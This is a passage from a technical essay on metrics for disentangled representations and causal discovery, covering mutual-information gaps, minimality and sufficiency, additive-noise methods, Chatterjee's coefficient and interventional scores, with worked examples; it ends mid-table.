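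Distance correlation uses the distances between all pairs of images, measured once in the factor and once in the code. It adjusts each table of distances so that its rows and columns average zero, then measures how closely the two tables correspond. Shifting a code doesn't change the distances, and rescaling it multiplies them all by the same number, so neither affects the result, but stretching the code unevenly does.

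The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) works in much the same way using similarities, typically exp(−(a − b)² / 2σ²) for two values a and b. Shifting a code doesn't change HSIC, but rescaling it does unless σ changes in proportion. HSIC also has no fixed maximum, so comparing codes with it requires normalising it first.

The randomized dependence coefficient (RDC) approximates the maximal correlation, which is the highest Pearson correlation between any function of one variable and any function of the other. It replaces each variable's values with their ranks, applies randomly chosen sine functions to the ranks, and finds the weighted sums of the results, one for each variable, that correlate most strongly.

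The table gives exact values for the mixed code z1 = 2·u1 + u2, ignoring the sign of correlations.

| Measure | Changes to a code that leave it the same | z1 with u1 | z1 with u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | shifting, rescaling, reversing | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Spearman | any that keep or reverse the order | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Distance correlation | shifting, rescaling, reversing | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| MIC | any that keep or reverse the order | 1 | 1 |
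| Mutual information | any reversible one | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Maximal correlation | any reversible one | 1 | 1 |

Changing the measure does not fix the average over matched pairs, which is at least 0.89 for every measure in the table with a maximum of 1. z1 is more strongly related to u1 than to u2 by Pearson, Spearman and distance correlation, but only because the encoder gave u1 twice the weight.

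In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn a causal abstraction from measurements of a detailed system. A causal abstraction is a simple causal model that responds to interventions as the detailed system does. They report MCC with Pearson, Spearman and RDC, along with the DCI scores. RDC is certain to stay the same only when a transformation keeps the order of a code's values, because its sine waves are a limited sample of all possible functions. The paper describes RDC as unaffected by nonlinear transformations of a code, which is true of the maximal correlation but not always of RDC.

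As a baseline, the paper reports the MCC between the true factors in its simulations and a random rotation of them, which mixes the factors without losing any information. This baseline was between 0.64 and 0.70, while the factors learned by the paper's method scored 0.73 to 0.93 in the same settings. An MCC of 0.7 is therefore no better than what thoroughly mixed factors get, and the lowest learned scores are barely above it.

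Their results also show that learned codes can contain all the information about the factors without being fully disentangled. In one setting with three factors, a linear regression on all the codes recovered every factor perfectly, with an R² of 1.00. But the MCC was 0.88 and DCI disentanglement was only 0.76, so some codes still mixed the factors.

Saulus and colleagues also applied the method to real networks whose internal concepts one can guess. They trained five small networks to decide whether a number is divisible by 6 and summarised the activity of each network's 96 hidden neurons in three learned codes. They then compared these codes with concepts that the task might require, such as divisibility by 2 and by 3, and with irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. The average MCC for the relevant concepts was 0.41 with Pearson and 0.72 with RDC, compared with 0.03 and 0.07 for the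 irrelevant ones. This difference shows that the codes carry information related to the task. But they point out that a low score for a particular concept would be hard to interpret, since the network may solve the problem another way.

All these scores are easiest to read when the factors are independent, as the two bits are.

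## What happens when the true factors depend on each other?

When the factors depend on each other, scores designed for independent factors can penalize a perfect representation. Suppose, for example, that u1 is a fair bit and u2 equals it 90 percent of the time. The two share 0.531 bits of information, and knowing either one leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other.

When u1 and u2 depend on each other, even an ideal encoder, which returns u1 and u2 as its two codes, scores lower. The code for u2 now carries 0.531 bits about u1, so the mutual information gap (MIG), which subtracts the second most informative code's information about a factor from the most informative code's, falls from 1 to 0.469. The modularity score falls from 1 to 0.72.

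MIG can even give a worse encoder a higher score. Suppose the first code is still u1, but the second records only whether the two bits agree. Neither code copies u2, so recovering it takes both. The agreement code is independent of each bit on its own, so MIG subtracts nothing for either factor. The gaps are 1 for u1 and 0.531 for u2, which average to a MIG of 0.77.

Some training methods favour this kind of encoder. An ordinary VAE has a prior in which the codes are independent. Copies of u1 and u2 can't match that prior because they depend on each other, whereas u1 and the agreement code are independent. Shen and colleagues prove that methods with independent priors fail to disentangle causally related factors even when they train with labels. For *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models and found that correlations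 built into the data reappeared in the codes.

Averages over matched pairs have the opposite fault, because dependence between the factors raises the scores of mixed codes. The Pearson correlation between u1 and the mixed code 2·u1 + u2 is 0.89 when the two bits are independent and 0.98 when they agree 90 percent of the time. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) gives an example with causally related factors in which the mean correlation coefficient reaches 1 even though the codes still mix two of the factors.

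### Changing the divisor

Watcharasupat and Lerch (2021), in *Evaluation of Latent Space Disentanglement in the Presence of Interdependent Attributes*, keep the gap but divide it by the largest value it could reach. If the best code copies factor i perfectly and the runner-up copies factor j perfectly, the gap is

H(i) − I(i;j) = H(i|j),

the uncertainty about factor i that remains once factor j is known. Their dependency-aware gap, DMIG, therefore divides by H(i|j) instead of H(i). If the runner-up code has no factor assigned to it, the divisor stays H(i), as in MIG. For the two bits, the perfect encoder gets 0.469 / 0.469 = 1.

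They tested DMIG on NSynth, a collection of four-second recordings of musical notes. They trained a VAE with 512 codes and tied two of them to brightness and depth, two strongly correlated properties of a note's sound. MIG stayed around 0.01 throughout training, even though the rank correlation between each property and its code showed that the codes had learned the properties. DMIG rose above 1, and most of the improvement in rank correlation came before DMIG reached 1. The test covered only one model and two properties.

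Watcharasupat and Lerch attribute the values above 1 to estimation error and to the entropy of continuous variables, which can be negative. Discrete factors can also score above 1, because the divisor is based on the assumption that the runner-up code copies its own factor perfectly. Suppose the first code is u1 and the second, meant for u2, is an unrelated coin toss. The gap for u1 is then a full bit, and DMIG for that factor is 1 / 0.469 = 2.13, more than twice the score of a perfect encoder. The score for u2 is −1.13, because the first code is more informative about u2 than the second. The average is 0.5, which hides both scores if a paper reports it alone.

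For a given factor and runner-up, the divisor depends only on the data, so DMIG ranks encoders exactly as MIG does. This explains why the two were almost perfectly proportional in the NSynth test. DMIG corrects the scale, so that a score of 0.01 no longer looks like a failure.

The documentation for Latte, a library that implements both gaps, recommends MIG for independent attributes. Latte also includes a version of DMIG that compares the two factors that share the most information with a given code. On this version, the code u1 scores (1 − 0.531) / 0.469 = 1, and the mixed code 2·u1 + u2 scores 0.

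### Conditioning on a code's own factor

A more direct repair is to ask what a code adds about other factors when its own factor is already known. Conditional mutual information measures this:

I(z;u2|u1) = H(u2|u1) − H(u2|z,u1).

If z is a copy of u1, it adds no information about u2 once u1 is known, so the conditional mutual information between z and u2 given u1 is 0. If z is 2·u1 + u2, it settles the remaining uncertainty about u2, and the conditional mutual information is 0.469 bits. The ordinary mutual information between z and u2 is 0.531 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second, so it is well above zero even when z is a faultless copy of u1.

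The same test works for a pendulum's shadow. Under an overhead light, a code equal to the shadow's length carries a great deal of information about the pendulum's angle, but it adds none once we know the length. If we make the code negative whenever the pendulum swings left, it adds exactly 1 bit about the angle beyond what the length tells us. That bit is the side of the swing, which a code for length does not need.

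Conditional mutual information can also be minimised during training. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) trains one group of codes for each attribute and requires that group to be independent of the others given the attribute. For most tasks there is no formula for the conditional mutual information, so the method trains a second network to tell real combinations of codes from shuffled ones, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable.

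### Minimality and sufficiency

Almudévar, Ortega and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Measuring Disentanglement for non-Independent Factors of Variation*, build two scores on this idea. Let X be the image, Y a factor and Z a code. Z is minimal for Y if it contains nothing about the image beyond what Y explains, and sufficient for Y if it contains everything the image reveals about Y:

minimal: I(Z;X|Y) = 0,

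sufficient: I(Y;X|Z) = 0.

A minimal code adds no information about the other factors or about nuisance factors. A code is sufficient exactly when all the codes together contain everything the image reveals about the factor and the other codes add nothing about that factor beyond what this code contains.

Real codes rarely meet either condition perfectly, so the scores are proportions:

minimality = I(Z;Y) / I(Z;X),

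sufficiency = I(Y;Z) / I(Y;X).

The overall minimality score is the average, over codes, of each code's highest minimality with any factor. The overall sufficiency score is the average, over factors, of each factor's highest sufficiency with any code. If the image determines both the code and the factor, the two divisors become H(Z) and H(Y) after binning, so computing the scores doesn't require a three-way table.

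The next table applies these scores to the correlated bits. DMIG assumes that the first code is meant for u1 and the second for u2. The last column gives the most information that any code adds about the other factor once its own factor is known.

| Codes | MIG | DMIG | Minimality | Sufficiency | Added (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 and u2 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| u1 and whether the bits agree | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
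| u1 and an unrelated coin toss | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 2·u1 + u2 and 2·u2 + u1 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.47 |
| u1, u2 and a second copy of each | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The perfect encoder scores 1 on DMIG, minimality and sufficiency. DMIG ranks the second row better than MIG does because it uses a fixed pairing of codes and factors. With the same pairing, MIG would be 0.23 there. Sufficiency alone does not detect the mixed codes in the fourth row, so it needs to be used with minimality. It is essentially the simpler average that Chen and colleagues rejected in favour of the gap.

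The second and third rows have the same four scores and differ only in the conditional column. There the third encoder scores better, even though it has lost part of u2 and the second keeps all the information about both bits, because a coin toss adds no information about either bit. One would have to predict u2 from both codes together to see that the second encoder still has it.

In the last row, neither minimality nor sufficiency penalises the duplicates. Almudévar and colleagues call a representation compact if the other codes add nothing about a factor once its own code is known, so a representation with a second copy of a code can still be compact. This is weaker than the usual requirement that only one code represent each factor, but it is probably acceptable, since some overlap between codes is unavoidable when the factors depend on each other.

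Minimality also penalises a code for recording more detail than its label, because the formula treats the extra detail as a nuisance. For example, a label may record only whether a person is smiling, while the code follows how broad the smile is. If the faces are evenly split between smiling and not smiling, and fill 20 bins of the code equally, H(Z) is 4.32 bits and the label explains at most 1 bit, so minimality cannot exceed 0.23. Codes without labels are penalised too. In Fan and colleagues' model, minimality would be about 0.06 even if the six labelled codes were perfect and the other 94 were as free of label information as intended.

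### What the experiments found

Almudévar and colleagues first tested the scores on codes built by formula. They drew four uniform random numbers, blended them to make four factors, and sorted each factor into five classes. One setting controlled how dependent the factors were, and another controlled how much each code mixed them. Each test used 5,000 samples and 20 bins. They required a good score to be 1 for unmixed codes at any level of dependence, and to rise with dependence when mixing was held fixed. Only minimality and sufficiency met both requirements.

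The second requirement is debatable. Their argument uses fruit as an example. When nearly all banana-shaped fruits are yellow, little is lost if a code for shape also picks up colour, because the colour mostly repeats the shape. But the encoder itself is no better at separating the two. At the maximum dependence in this experiment, the four factors always have the same value, so every encoder returns the same codes whatever its mixing setting. Calculated from the formulas, ignoring binning, fully mixed codes, which average the four factors, have a minimality of 0.06 and a sufficiency of 0.09 when the factors are independent. At maximum dependence, both are 1. Those scores are defensible, since there is nothing left to separate, but a high score on strongly dependent data may therefore reflect the data more than the encoder.

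Another of their results looks wrong. They report that MIG does not reach 1 even when the factors are independent and the codes are unmixed. MIG should be within about 0.002 of 1 at this sample size according to the formula, so their implementation may differ from the usual one.

In a second test, they added noise unrelated to any factor. Minimality fell as the noise grew, and no other score responded. This agrees with an experiment in an earlier version of the paper, where they measured modularity by comparing how well a code can be predicted from its own factor and from all the factors. A code of random numbers scored high on modularity because both predictions were equally useless, but its minimality was close to zero.

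They then trained 36 encoders on each of three image data sets, combining six architectures with six training methods. They made one, two or three pairs of factors dependent, or made one factor depend on all the others. They compared how each score ranked the encoders with how well a classifier trained on 1,000 examples could predict each factor from a single code. Sufficiency agreed best with the classifier when the factors were independent, and its agreement stayed stable as dependence grew, while the other scores' agreement dropped sharply. Minimality agreed best with a score for how well a code withstands changes to the other factors, and most other scores correlated with it weakly or negatively. The paper plots these correlations but doesn't give their values.

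The first result is not very surprising, because sufficiency measures how much of a factor a single code contains, and the classifier measures nearly the same thing. But it does show that subtracting the second most informative code's mutual information with the factor, as MIG does, is harmful when that code is informative because it encodes a correlated factor.

### When one factor nearly determines another

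Estimating how much information a code adds about one factor, given another, requires a three-way table of the code and both factors. With 20 bins per variable, 10,000 images are spread over 8,000 cells. Even if the three variables are unrelated, chance alone makes the code appear to add about 0.6 bits, compared with about 0.03 bits in a two-way table of the code and one factor. A full table of the code and four factors would have 3.2 million cells.

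Minimality and sufficiency avoid this problem by using only pairs, but we can't tell from a low minimality whether the extra information concerns another factor, a nuisance or finer detail. They also require much more computation when a code is a block of numbers. A block of four, like those in CausalVAE, would need 160,000 bins, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that the number grows exponentially.

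All the evidence on whether a code copies u1 or u2 comes from images in which the two bits differ, so more images won't help if the bits hardly ever differ.

| How often the bits agree | Images in 10,000 where they differ | H(u2\|u1), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.469 |
| 99% | 100 | 0.081 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.011 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

DMIG divides by H(u2|u1), so the smaller H(u2|u1) is, the more an error in the gap changes the score. An error of 0.01 bits in the gap moves the score by 0.02 in the first row, 0.12 in the second and 0.88 in the third. In the last row the score is 0 / 0. This happens with shadow length under a fixed overhead light, because the pendulum's angle determines it completely.

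A factor can also depend on several others at once. In Pendulum, when the light moves, the two angles together determine the shadow, but neither does alone. *Who Guards the Guardians?* tested this case with made-up factors, one of which was a function of two others. Leaving that factor out of the representation loses no information, since the other two still determine it. Yet every score the paper tested responded as if the factor had been independent. When one factor was instead a function of only one other, regression-based scores penalised encoders that had recovered every retained factor perfectly, only because the dependent factor was hard to predict.

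### Scoring on data where the factors are independent

Another approach changes the test data instead of the score. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) trains models on correlated data and scores them on test sets without the correlation. In its comparison, methods that forced codes to be independent without conditioning had little mutual information left to penalise, but also lost information about the factors.

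If u1 and u2 are independent in the test set, the perfect encoder gets a MIG of 1 and the encoder with the agreement code gets 0.5, which ranks them correctly. Building such a test set from recorded data requires enough images of the rare combinations. If the two bits agree in 99 percent of 10,000 images, each kind of disagreement appears in only about 50, so a balanced test set can have only about 200 images. A program that draws the images can produce as many as needed, but for Pendulum some would have shadows that don't fit the light, and an encoder may respond to those differently than to ordinary images.

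*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) relaxes the training requirement instead. It requires only that every combination of code values be possible, however rare. A code that copies the correlated bits meets this requirement because all four combinations occur, but one that copies the Pendulum factors does not, because two given angles allow only one shadow.

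All these repairs are computed from how often values occur together, which doesn't determine what causes the dependence. If u1 is a coin toss and u2 is a copy with a one in ten chance of error, both bits are 0 in 45 percent of cases, both are 1 in 45 percent, and they differ in the other 10 percent. These percentages, and therefore every score in this section, stay the same if u2 is the coin toss and u1 is the faulty copy.

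## Can a measure of dependence show what causes what?

A measure of dependence cannot by itself show what causes what, because systems with different causal structures can produce the same data. It can reveal some causal relations if we add assumptions about how the data arose, and more if we intervene on the system.

### Three models of the same data

Let N₁, N₂ and Z be independent standard normal variables. Each model in the table produces two factors, X and Y.

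| Model | Equations | Mean of Y after observing X = 2 | Mean of Y under do(X = 2) | Mean of X under do(Y = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | X = N₁, Y = 0.8·X + 0.6·N₂ | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Y causes X | Y = N₁, X = 0.8·Y + 0.6·N₂ | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Z causes both | X = √0.8·Z + √0.2·N₁, Y = √0.8·Z + √0.2·N₂ | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

In every model, X and Y are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. These numbers fix the joint distribution completely, so the three scatter plots differ only by sampling chance. The mutual information is

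−½ log₂(1 − 0.8²) = 0.737 bits

each time. MIC and TIC agree across the models too, as does any other number that depends only on the joint distribution. Collecting more data doesn't help.

The models' predictions differ only when someone sets a variable. If X causes Y, do(X = 2) changes the mean of Y to 1.6. If Y causes X, or if Z causes both, the intervention does not affect Y, so the mean of Y stays at 0. Distinguishing these last two cases requires a second intervention, on Y.

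*Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) defines X as a cause of Y if the distribution of Y under do(X = x) depends on x. As an example of a common cause, it notes that countries with more breeding storks have more human births, probably because larger countries have more of both.

The ambiguity extends beyond normal distributions to any continuous X and Y. Let E be the percentile of Y among cases with the same X. E is uniform whatever the value of X, so it is independent of X. Since X and E together determine Y, we can write Y as a function of X and independent noise. Swapping X and Y in this construction gives X as a function of Y and independent noise, so either direction can reproduce the data.

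The number of causal models that fit the same data grows quickly with the number of variables. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) considers binary variables that always equal one another, because one is a fair coin toss and each of the others copies one parent. With four variables, 64 different graphs produce identical data. In all 64, every pair of variables has a mutual information of 1 bit and a MIC of 1. Experiments could reveal the graph, because setting one variable to 0 would also set its descendants to 0 but leave the others as fair coin tosses.

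Another of Emadi's constructions has 512 models of seven variables that all produce the same distribution. If each model is equally likely to be the true one, no method that uses only observational data can identify it with probability greater than 1/512, however large the sample. Three interventions are enough to identify it if the exact distribution after each one is known.

These examples are deliberately extreme, but the problem is general. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts that Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data are not enough to answer some questions about interventions.

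### What conditional independence can reveal

With three or more variables, patterns of dependence can rule out some causal graphs, given two assumptions. The Markov assumption is that once we know a variable's direct causes, it is independent of everything it doesn't influence. The faithfulness assumption is that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies.

Suppose X and Y are each linked to Z but not to each other. Three of the possible graphs are X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y. In all three, X and Y are dependent but become independent once we know Z. Tests of independence cannot tell these graphs apart, so they belong to the same equivalence class. Such a class may contain many graphs or only one.

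The remaining graph is X → Z ← Y, in which Z is called a collider. Here X and Y are independent until we learn Z. Mooij and colleagues use a car that won't start as an example. Let X be an empty battery and Y a broken starter, and suppose that each occurs independently in 10 percent of cars and that either one stops the car from starting. Then 19 percent of cars don't start, and among these:

- 53 percent have a broken starter.
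- If the battery is fine, the starter must be broken.
- If the battery is empty, the chance of a broken starter is only 10 percent.

The battery provides no information about the starter among all cars, but it provides 0.75 bits among those that don't start. No other arrangement of two arrows between X, Z and Y produces this pattern, so we can infer the direction of both arrows without an experiment, provided that no hidden variable influences two of the three.

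The same example shows how the choice of data can create dependence. A mechanic who sees only cars that don't start would find batteries and starters strongly related, although neither affects the other. A collection of photographs could mislead in the same way if people had chosen them for something that two factors both affect.

Colliders would be very useful for the Pendulum data, where both shadow measurements are colliders between the two angles. If the shadow measurements had independent noise, and the data were faithful, the correct graph would be the only one in its equivalence class. But the actual data are noiseless. In the simplified equations,

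shadow length = 2·|shadow position − h·tan l|,

where h is the pivot's height and l is the light's angle. Once we know the light's angle and the shadow's position, the pendulum's angle adds nothing about the length. An algorithm that relies on faithfulness would therefore delete the arrow from the pendulum's angle to the shadow's length, which is a real one.

Conditional independence is also difficult to test. Chatterjee (2022), in *A survey of some recent developments in measures of association*, cites a result by Shah and Peters showing that no useful test can control its false positive rate without assumptions about smoothness.

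Emadi shows that when the causal graph is known in advance, observational data determine the effects of interventions if the noises are independent and every combination of values can occur. If there are hidden common causes, some effects can remain undetermined even when the graph is known.

### What the residuals can reveal

Conditional independence can't give a direction for a single pair of variables, because there is no third variable to condition on. Some methods instead assume that the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise:

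Y = f(X) + E.

The method predicts Y from X and measures how strongly the errors, or residuals, depend on X. It then predicts X from Y and measures how strongly those residuals depend on Y. It takes the direction with less dependence as the causal one.

For example, let X and E each be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and let Y = X + E. Predicting Y from X leaves E as the residual, which is independent of X. In the other direction, the best prediction of X is Y/2. If Y is 2, X must be 1 and the residual is 0. If Y is 0, the residual can be −1, 0 or 1, so the spread of the residuals depends on Y. The mutual information between input and residual is 0 bits in the correct direction and 1.22 bits in the wrong one.

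The Pearson correlation between input and residual is zero in both directions, so this method needs a measure that detects other kinds of dependence. Mooij and colleagues mostly use the Hilbert–Schmidt criterion, HSIC, but mention MIC as an alternative. TIC might be a better choice than MIC because it is a test of dependence. Either measure would contribute to a causal conclusion only because of the assumption about the noise.

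The method fails for the normal variables in the three models because both directions fit perfectly. Predicting X from Y leaves the residual X − 0.8·Y, which is independent of Y, and predicting Y from X leaves a residual that is independent of X. According to Mooij and colleagues, researchers have proved that the direction can be identified if the relation is linear and the variables are not normal, and nearly always if the relation is curved and the noise is additive.

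In practice the method is unreliable. Mooij and colleagues collected 100 real pairs of variables with known causal directions, such as the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. One of the best methods, which used additive noise, chose the correct direction for 63 percent of them, with an uncertainty of 10 percentage points, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They caution that statistically significant conclusions would require more data. The task was also easier than many real ones, because they assumed that one variable in each pair caused the other, with no common cause, selection or feedback.

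Additive noise would be a poor assumption for the relationship between the pendulum's angle and the shadow's length. If we treat the light's angle as noise, the same movement of the light may lengthen the shadow at one pendulum angle and shorten it at another.

### Why an asymmetric coefficient isn't a causal one

Mutual information and MIC give the same score in both directions, so a measure with different scores may look better suited to causes. Chatterjee (2019), in *A New Coefficient of Correlation*, proposed one of the best known. Sort the n data points by X and let rᵢ be the rank of the i-th point's Y value. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

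ξ(X,Y) = 1 − 3·Σ|rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ| / (n² − 1).

When Y closely follows X, neighbouring points have similar ranks and the sum is small. With unlimited data, ξ is 0 exactly when the variables are independent and 1 exactly when Y is a function of X. It therefore avoids one of MIC's faults. The scatter plot of two solid squares has a MIC of 1 but a ξ of 0.5.

The coefficient is asymmetric because Y can be a function of X without X being a function of Y. Under an overhead light, the pendulum's angle determines the shadow's length, so ξ from angle to length is 1. The length does not determine which side the pendulum is on, and ξ from length to angle is 0.25. The larger value happens to match the causal direction here.

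Chatterjee's coefficient ξ is much higher in the wrong causal direction in one of his own examples, which uses Francis Galton's 1875 measurements of sweet peas from 700 pairs of mother and daughter plants. ξ is about 0.11 from mother to daughter and about 0.92 from daughter to mother, although the daughters' peas did not determine the size of their mothers'. In the recorded data, however, each daughter diameter occurs with only one mother diameter, which can be identified from the digits after the decimal point. For instance, 13.77, 14.77 and 15.77 all belong to mothers with a diameter of 15. Chatterjee attributes the pattern to a quirk in how the data were collected or recorded.

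An effect can also determine its cause. If people choose a city first and then an address within it, the address determines the city but not the other way round. And in each of the three normal models, ξ is 0.42 in both directions, so comparing the two values gives no hint about which variable is the cause.

*Directional Dependence of Extreme Events* (2026) rightly presents its asymmetric coefficient, which compares how extreme values of two variables occur together, as a descriptive tool that can suggest where to look for causes but cannot establish them. *Causal Discovery via Simultaneous DAG Recovery Using the Angles Space* (2025) goes further and proposes recovering causal graphs from directional measures such as Chatterjee's. Any such method must assume a connection between the direction of better prediction and the direction of cause, and this connection can fail, as it does with the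 peas.

### When the variables are learned too

So far X and Y have been measured quantities, but the codes in a representation are estimates. Without further information, many choices of codes are equally good.

Suppose two independent standard normal factors, z₁ and z₂, generate a set of images. Now define

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These are also independent standard normal variables. A decoder that first recovers z₁ and z₂ from a and b can generate the same images. It is therefore impossible to tell from the images whether the factors were z₁ and z₂ or a and b, even though a and b each mix both original factors.

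Locatello and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any set of independent factors with a probability density. The factors can be completely mixed in infinitely many ways without changing their joint distribution. Komanduri and colleagues describe one way, which is to stretch each factor so that it follows a normal distribution, rotate the result, and undo the stretching. Recovering the factors without supervision is therefore impossible in general, although it may succeed on particular data if the network's built-in biases suit that data.

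The causal graph is just as uncertain. If X causes Y as in the model above, a network could use X and Y as its codes, with an arrow in either direction. It could also use X and the noise N₂, with no arrow between them, and compute Y in the decoder. All of these networks could produce identical images.

An identifiability theorem states conditions under which this freedom disappears, apart from harmless changes, usually reordering the codes and rescaling each one separately, possibly non-linearly. These theorems assume unlimited data and a model that fits perfectly, so their guarantees may not hold for a network trained on a finite data set.

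One remedy is to use data from several environments. If z₁ and z₂ both have variance 1 in one environment, but z₁ has variance 4 in another, the mixed codes a and b are independent in the first environment and have a correlation of 0.6 in the second. Requiring the codes to be independent in both environments would therefore rule out a and b. Komanduri and colleagues describe a general version of this approach, the identifiable VAE, in which the prior depends on extra information such as a class label or the time. Yang and colleagues based CausalVAE's label-centred prior on the same idea.

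Another remedy is to use pairs of images from before and after an intervention. If the intervention changes only z₁, a code for z₁ changes and a code for z₂ doesn't, whereas a and b both change. The network doesn't need to be given the factor's value, but the data must come from a process in which some factors stay fixed.

Labels settle which factor a code should represent, but the labels can have the same causal ambiguity as X and Y. CausalVAE chooses its initial graph by predicting each label from the others. In a simplified version with two labels and linear predictions, let V(X) and V(Y) be their variances and r their correlation. The total squared error is

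V(X) + (1 − r²)·V(Y) for an arrow from X to Y,

V(Y) + (1 − r²)·V(X) for an arrow from Y to X.

If the variances are equal, the two graphs have the same error. Otherwise, the graph with the arrow into the more variable label has the smaller error, whatever the true direction. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres could therefore reverse the arrow. These formulas don't apply exactly to CausalVAE, which uses a logistic function for its predictions. With more labels, there may also be colliders that contain real information about direction, but predicting labels well is still not evidence that the direction is right.

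Even a correctly identified code may be unsuitable for a causal calculation. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* points out that a non-linear rescaling, which most of these theorems allow, can change the average effect of a treatment. Suppose Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability under do(X = 0), and 0 or 2 with equal probability under do(X = 1). The mean of Y rises by 1, but if the code for Y equals Y³, the code's mean rises by 4. Estimating the effect in the original units therefore requires a direct measurement of Y or some other way to undo the rescaling. The paper notes that a rescaled code is adequate for some other purposes, such as adjusting for a common cause.

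### Three different causal claims

When people call a representation causal, they may mean that a factor affects a code, that a code affects the model's output, or that the relations among the codes match those among the factors, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

The easiest causal claim to support is that a factor affects a code, because the direction is already known. The factor affects the image and the encoder computes the code from the image, so the code can't affect the factor. If a program draws the factors at random and independently, as in Shape3D, the data amount to a randomised experiment. Dependence between a factor and a code then shows that changing the factor changes the code, and a high MIC is good evidence of that dependence.

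A high MIC is weaker evidence when the factors depend on each other. For this case, *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* proposes a score called T-MEX. For every pair of code and factor, it tests whether the code still depends on the factor once all the other factors are known. The score is the number of tests whose result differs from what the intended representation would produce, so lower is better. With four codes for four factors, 12 of the 16 pairs should show no dependence. If each test has a false-alarm rate of up to 5 percent and misses no real dependence, a perfect encoder has an expected score of up to 12 × 0.05 = 0.6.

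T-MEX would be misleading on noiseless Pendulum data. In the simplified equations, any three factors determine the fourth, so no code can depend on its own factor once the other three are known. Even a perfect encoder would therefore have about four mismatches. The definition of T-MEX assumes the variables have a joint density, which rules out this case.

To test whether a code drives the model's output, one changes the code and checks whether the decoder's image changes. Dependence between a code and a factor is not enough to show this. If two codes both copy the pendulum's angle but the decoder uses only one of them, both have a MIC of 1 with the angle, yet changing the unused code leaves the image the same. A code may also be unrelated to any labelled factor and still change the background of every image.

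**The relations among codes match those among factors.** A network can meet the other two conditions and still get these relations wrong, like the Pendulum network whose arrows ran from the shadow to the angles. Suppose Y causes X in the world, but the network has an arrow from X to Y. Then do(X = 2) moves the mean of Y to 1.6 in the network but leaves it at 0 in the world.

Intervening on the network alone would not reveal the mistake, because in CausalVAE a change to one code affects only the codes further along the learned arrows, and this would also be true if every arrow were reversed. Detecting the mistake requires comparing the network's response with what happens when someone sets the factor itself. This is easy for Pendulum, where a program can redraw the scene with a new angle or shadow, but nobody can set the age or gender of a person in a CelebA photograph and retake the picture.

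## Do scores built on interventions test causal structure?

Scores built on interventions test causal structure only in part. Some can show that a code varies with a single factor, or that it controls a single part of the image. Scores for relations among codes measure how well a model matches a causal graph the researcher already has, using interventions only on the model. A good score therefore means the model agrees with that graph, which may not be true of the world.

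### Codes that respond to one factor

The interventional robustness score, which Suter and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests how far a code moves when its own factor is held fixed and the other factors are set to new values. When u2 changes, a copy of the coin toss u1 doesn't move, while the mixed code 2·u1 + u2 moves by 1, a third of its range.

A code can be robust simply because it responds to nothing. Reddy, L and Balasubramanian (2021), in *On Causally Disentangled Representations*, found that a model could get a good robustness score after very little training, while its reconstructions were still bad. They also object that one code can represent two strongly correlated factors without being penalized.

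Their unconfoundedness score checks for such sharing. It first assigns a set of codes to each factor, then compares the sets:

unconfoundedness = 1 − average over pairs of factors of (codes in both sets) / (codes in either set).

Suppose a network trained on Shape3D gives every factor its own code, except that wall colour and floor colour share one. The fraction is 1 for that pair and 0 for the other 14 pairs, so the score is 1 − 1/15 = 0.93. Storing an angle as a sine and a cosine does not lower the score, provided no other factor uses those two codes.

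The result depends on how one assigns codes to factors, which Reddy and colleagues do using the robustness score. Of the mixed codes 2·u1 + u2 and 2·u2 + u1, the first is more robust for u1 and the second for u2. If one assigns each factor only its most robust code, the sets don't overlap and the mixed codes get a perfect score of 1. The score also assumes that no factor causes another, although factors may share a common cause. Pendulum doesn't meet this assumption because the angles cause the shadow.

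The FactorVAE metric, which Kim and Mnih proposed in 2018, uses the opposite test. It fixes one factor, varies the rest and finds the code that varies least. The score is how accurately the fixed factor can be predicted from which code varied least. A causal variant has to fix the factor by intervention, and even that may not be enough. Under an overhead light, setting the pendulum to 30 degrees also fixes the shadow's length at 0.5, so the codes for angle and length are both constant. To separate them, the program must also set the length at random, which produces physically impossible shadows.

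### Testing a code while the other factors are known

T-MEX, the score from *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* described earlier, needs no interventions. It counts how often a code's dependence on a factor, given the other factors, differs from the intended pattern.

The paper tried it on a simulation with five variables, whose equations are as follows (each e is separate standard normal noise, and the names T and Y stand for treatment and outcome):

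Z1 = e, T = Z1 + e, Y = Z1 + T + e, Z2 = Z1 + Y + e, Z3 = Z1 + Z2 + e.

The task is to estimate the effect of T on Y, whose true value is 1. Z1 is a common cause of T and Y, and a regression that ignores it gives 1.5. Z1 is unobserved, so a network has to learn a code for it from two sets of data, one that mixes Z1 with Z2 and one that mixes Z1 with Z3. The table shows averages over 50 data sets of 4,096 points for three versions of the network. R² is the share of a factor's variance that the code predicts.

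| Network | T-MEX | R² for Z1 | R² for Z2 | R² for Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
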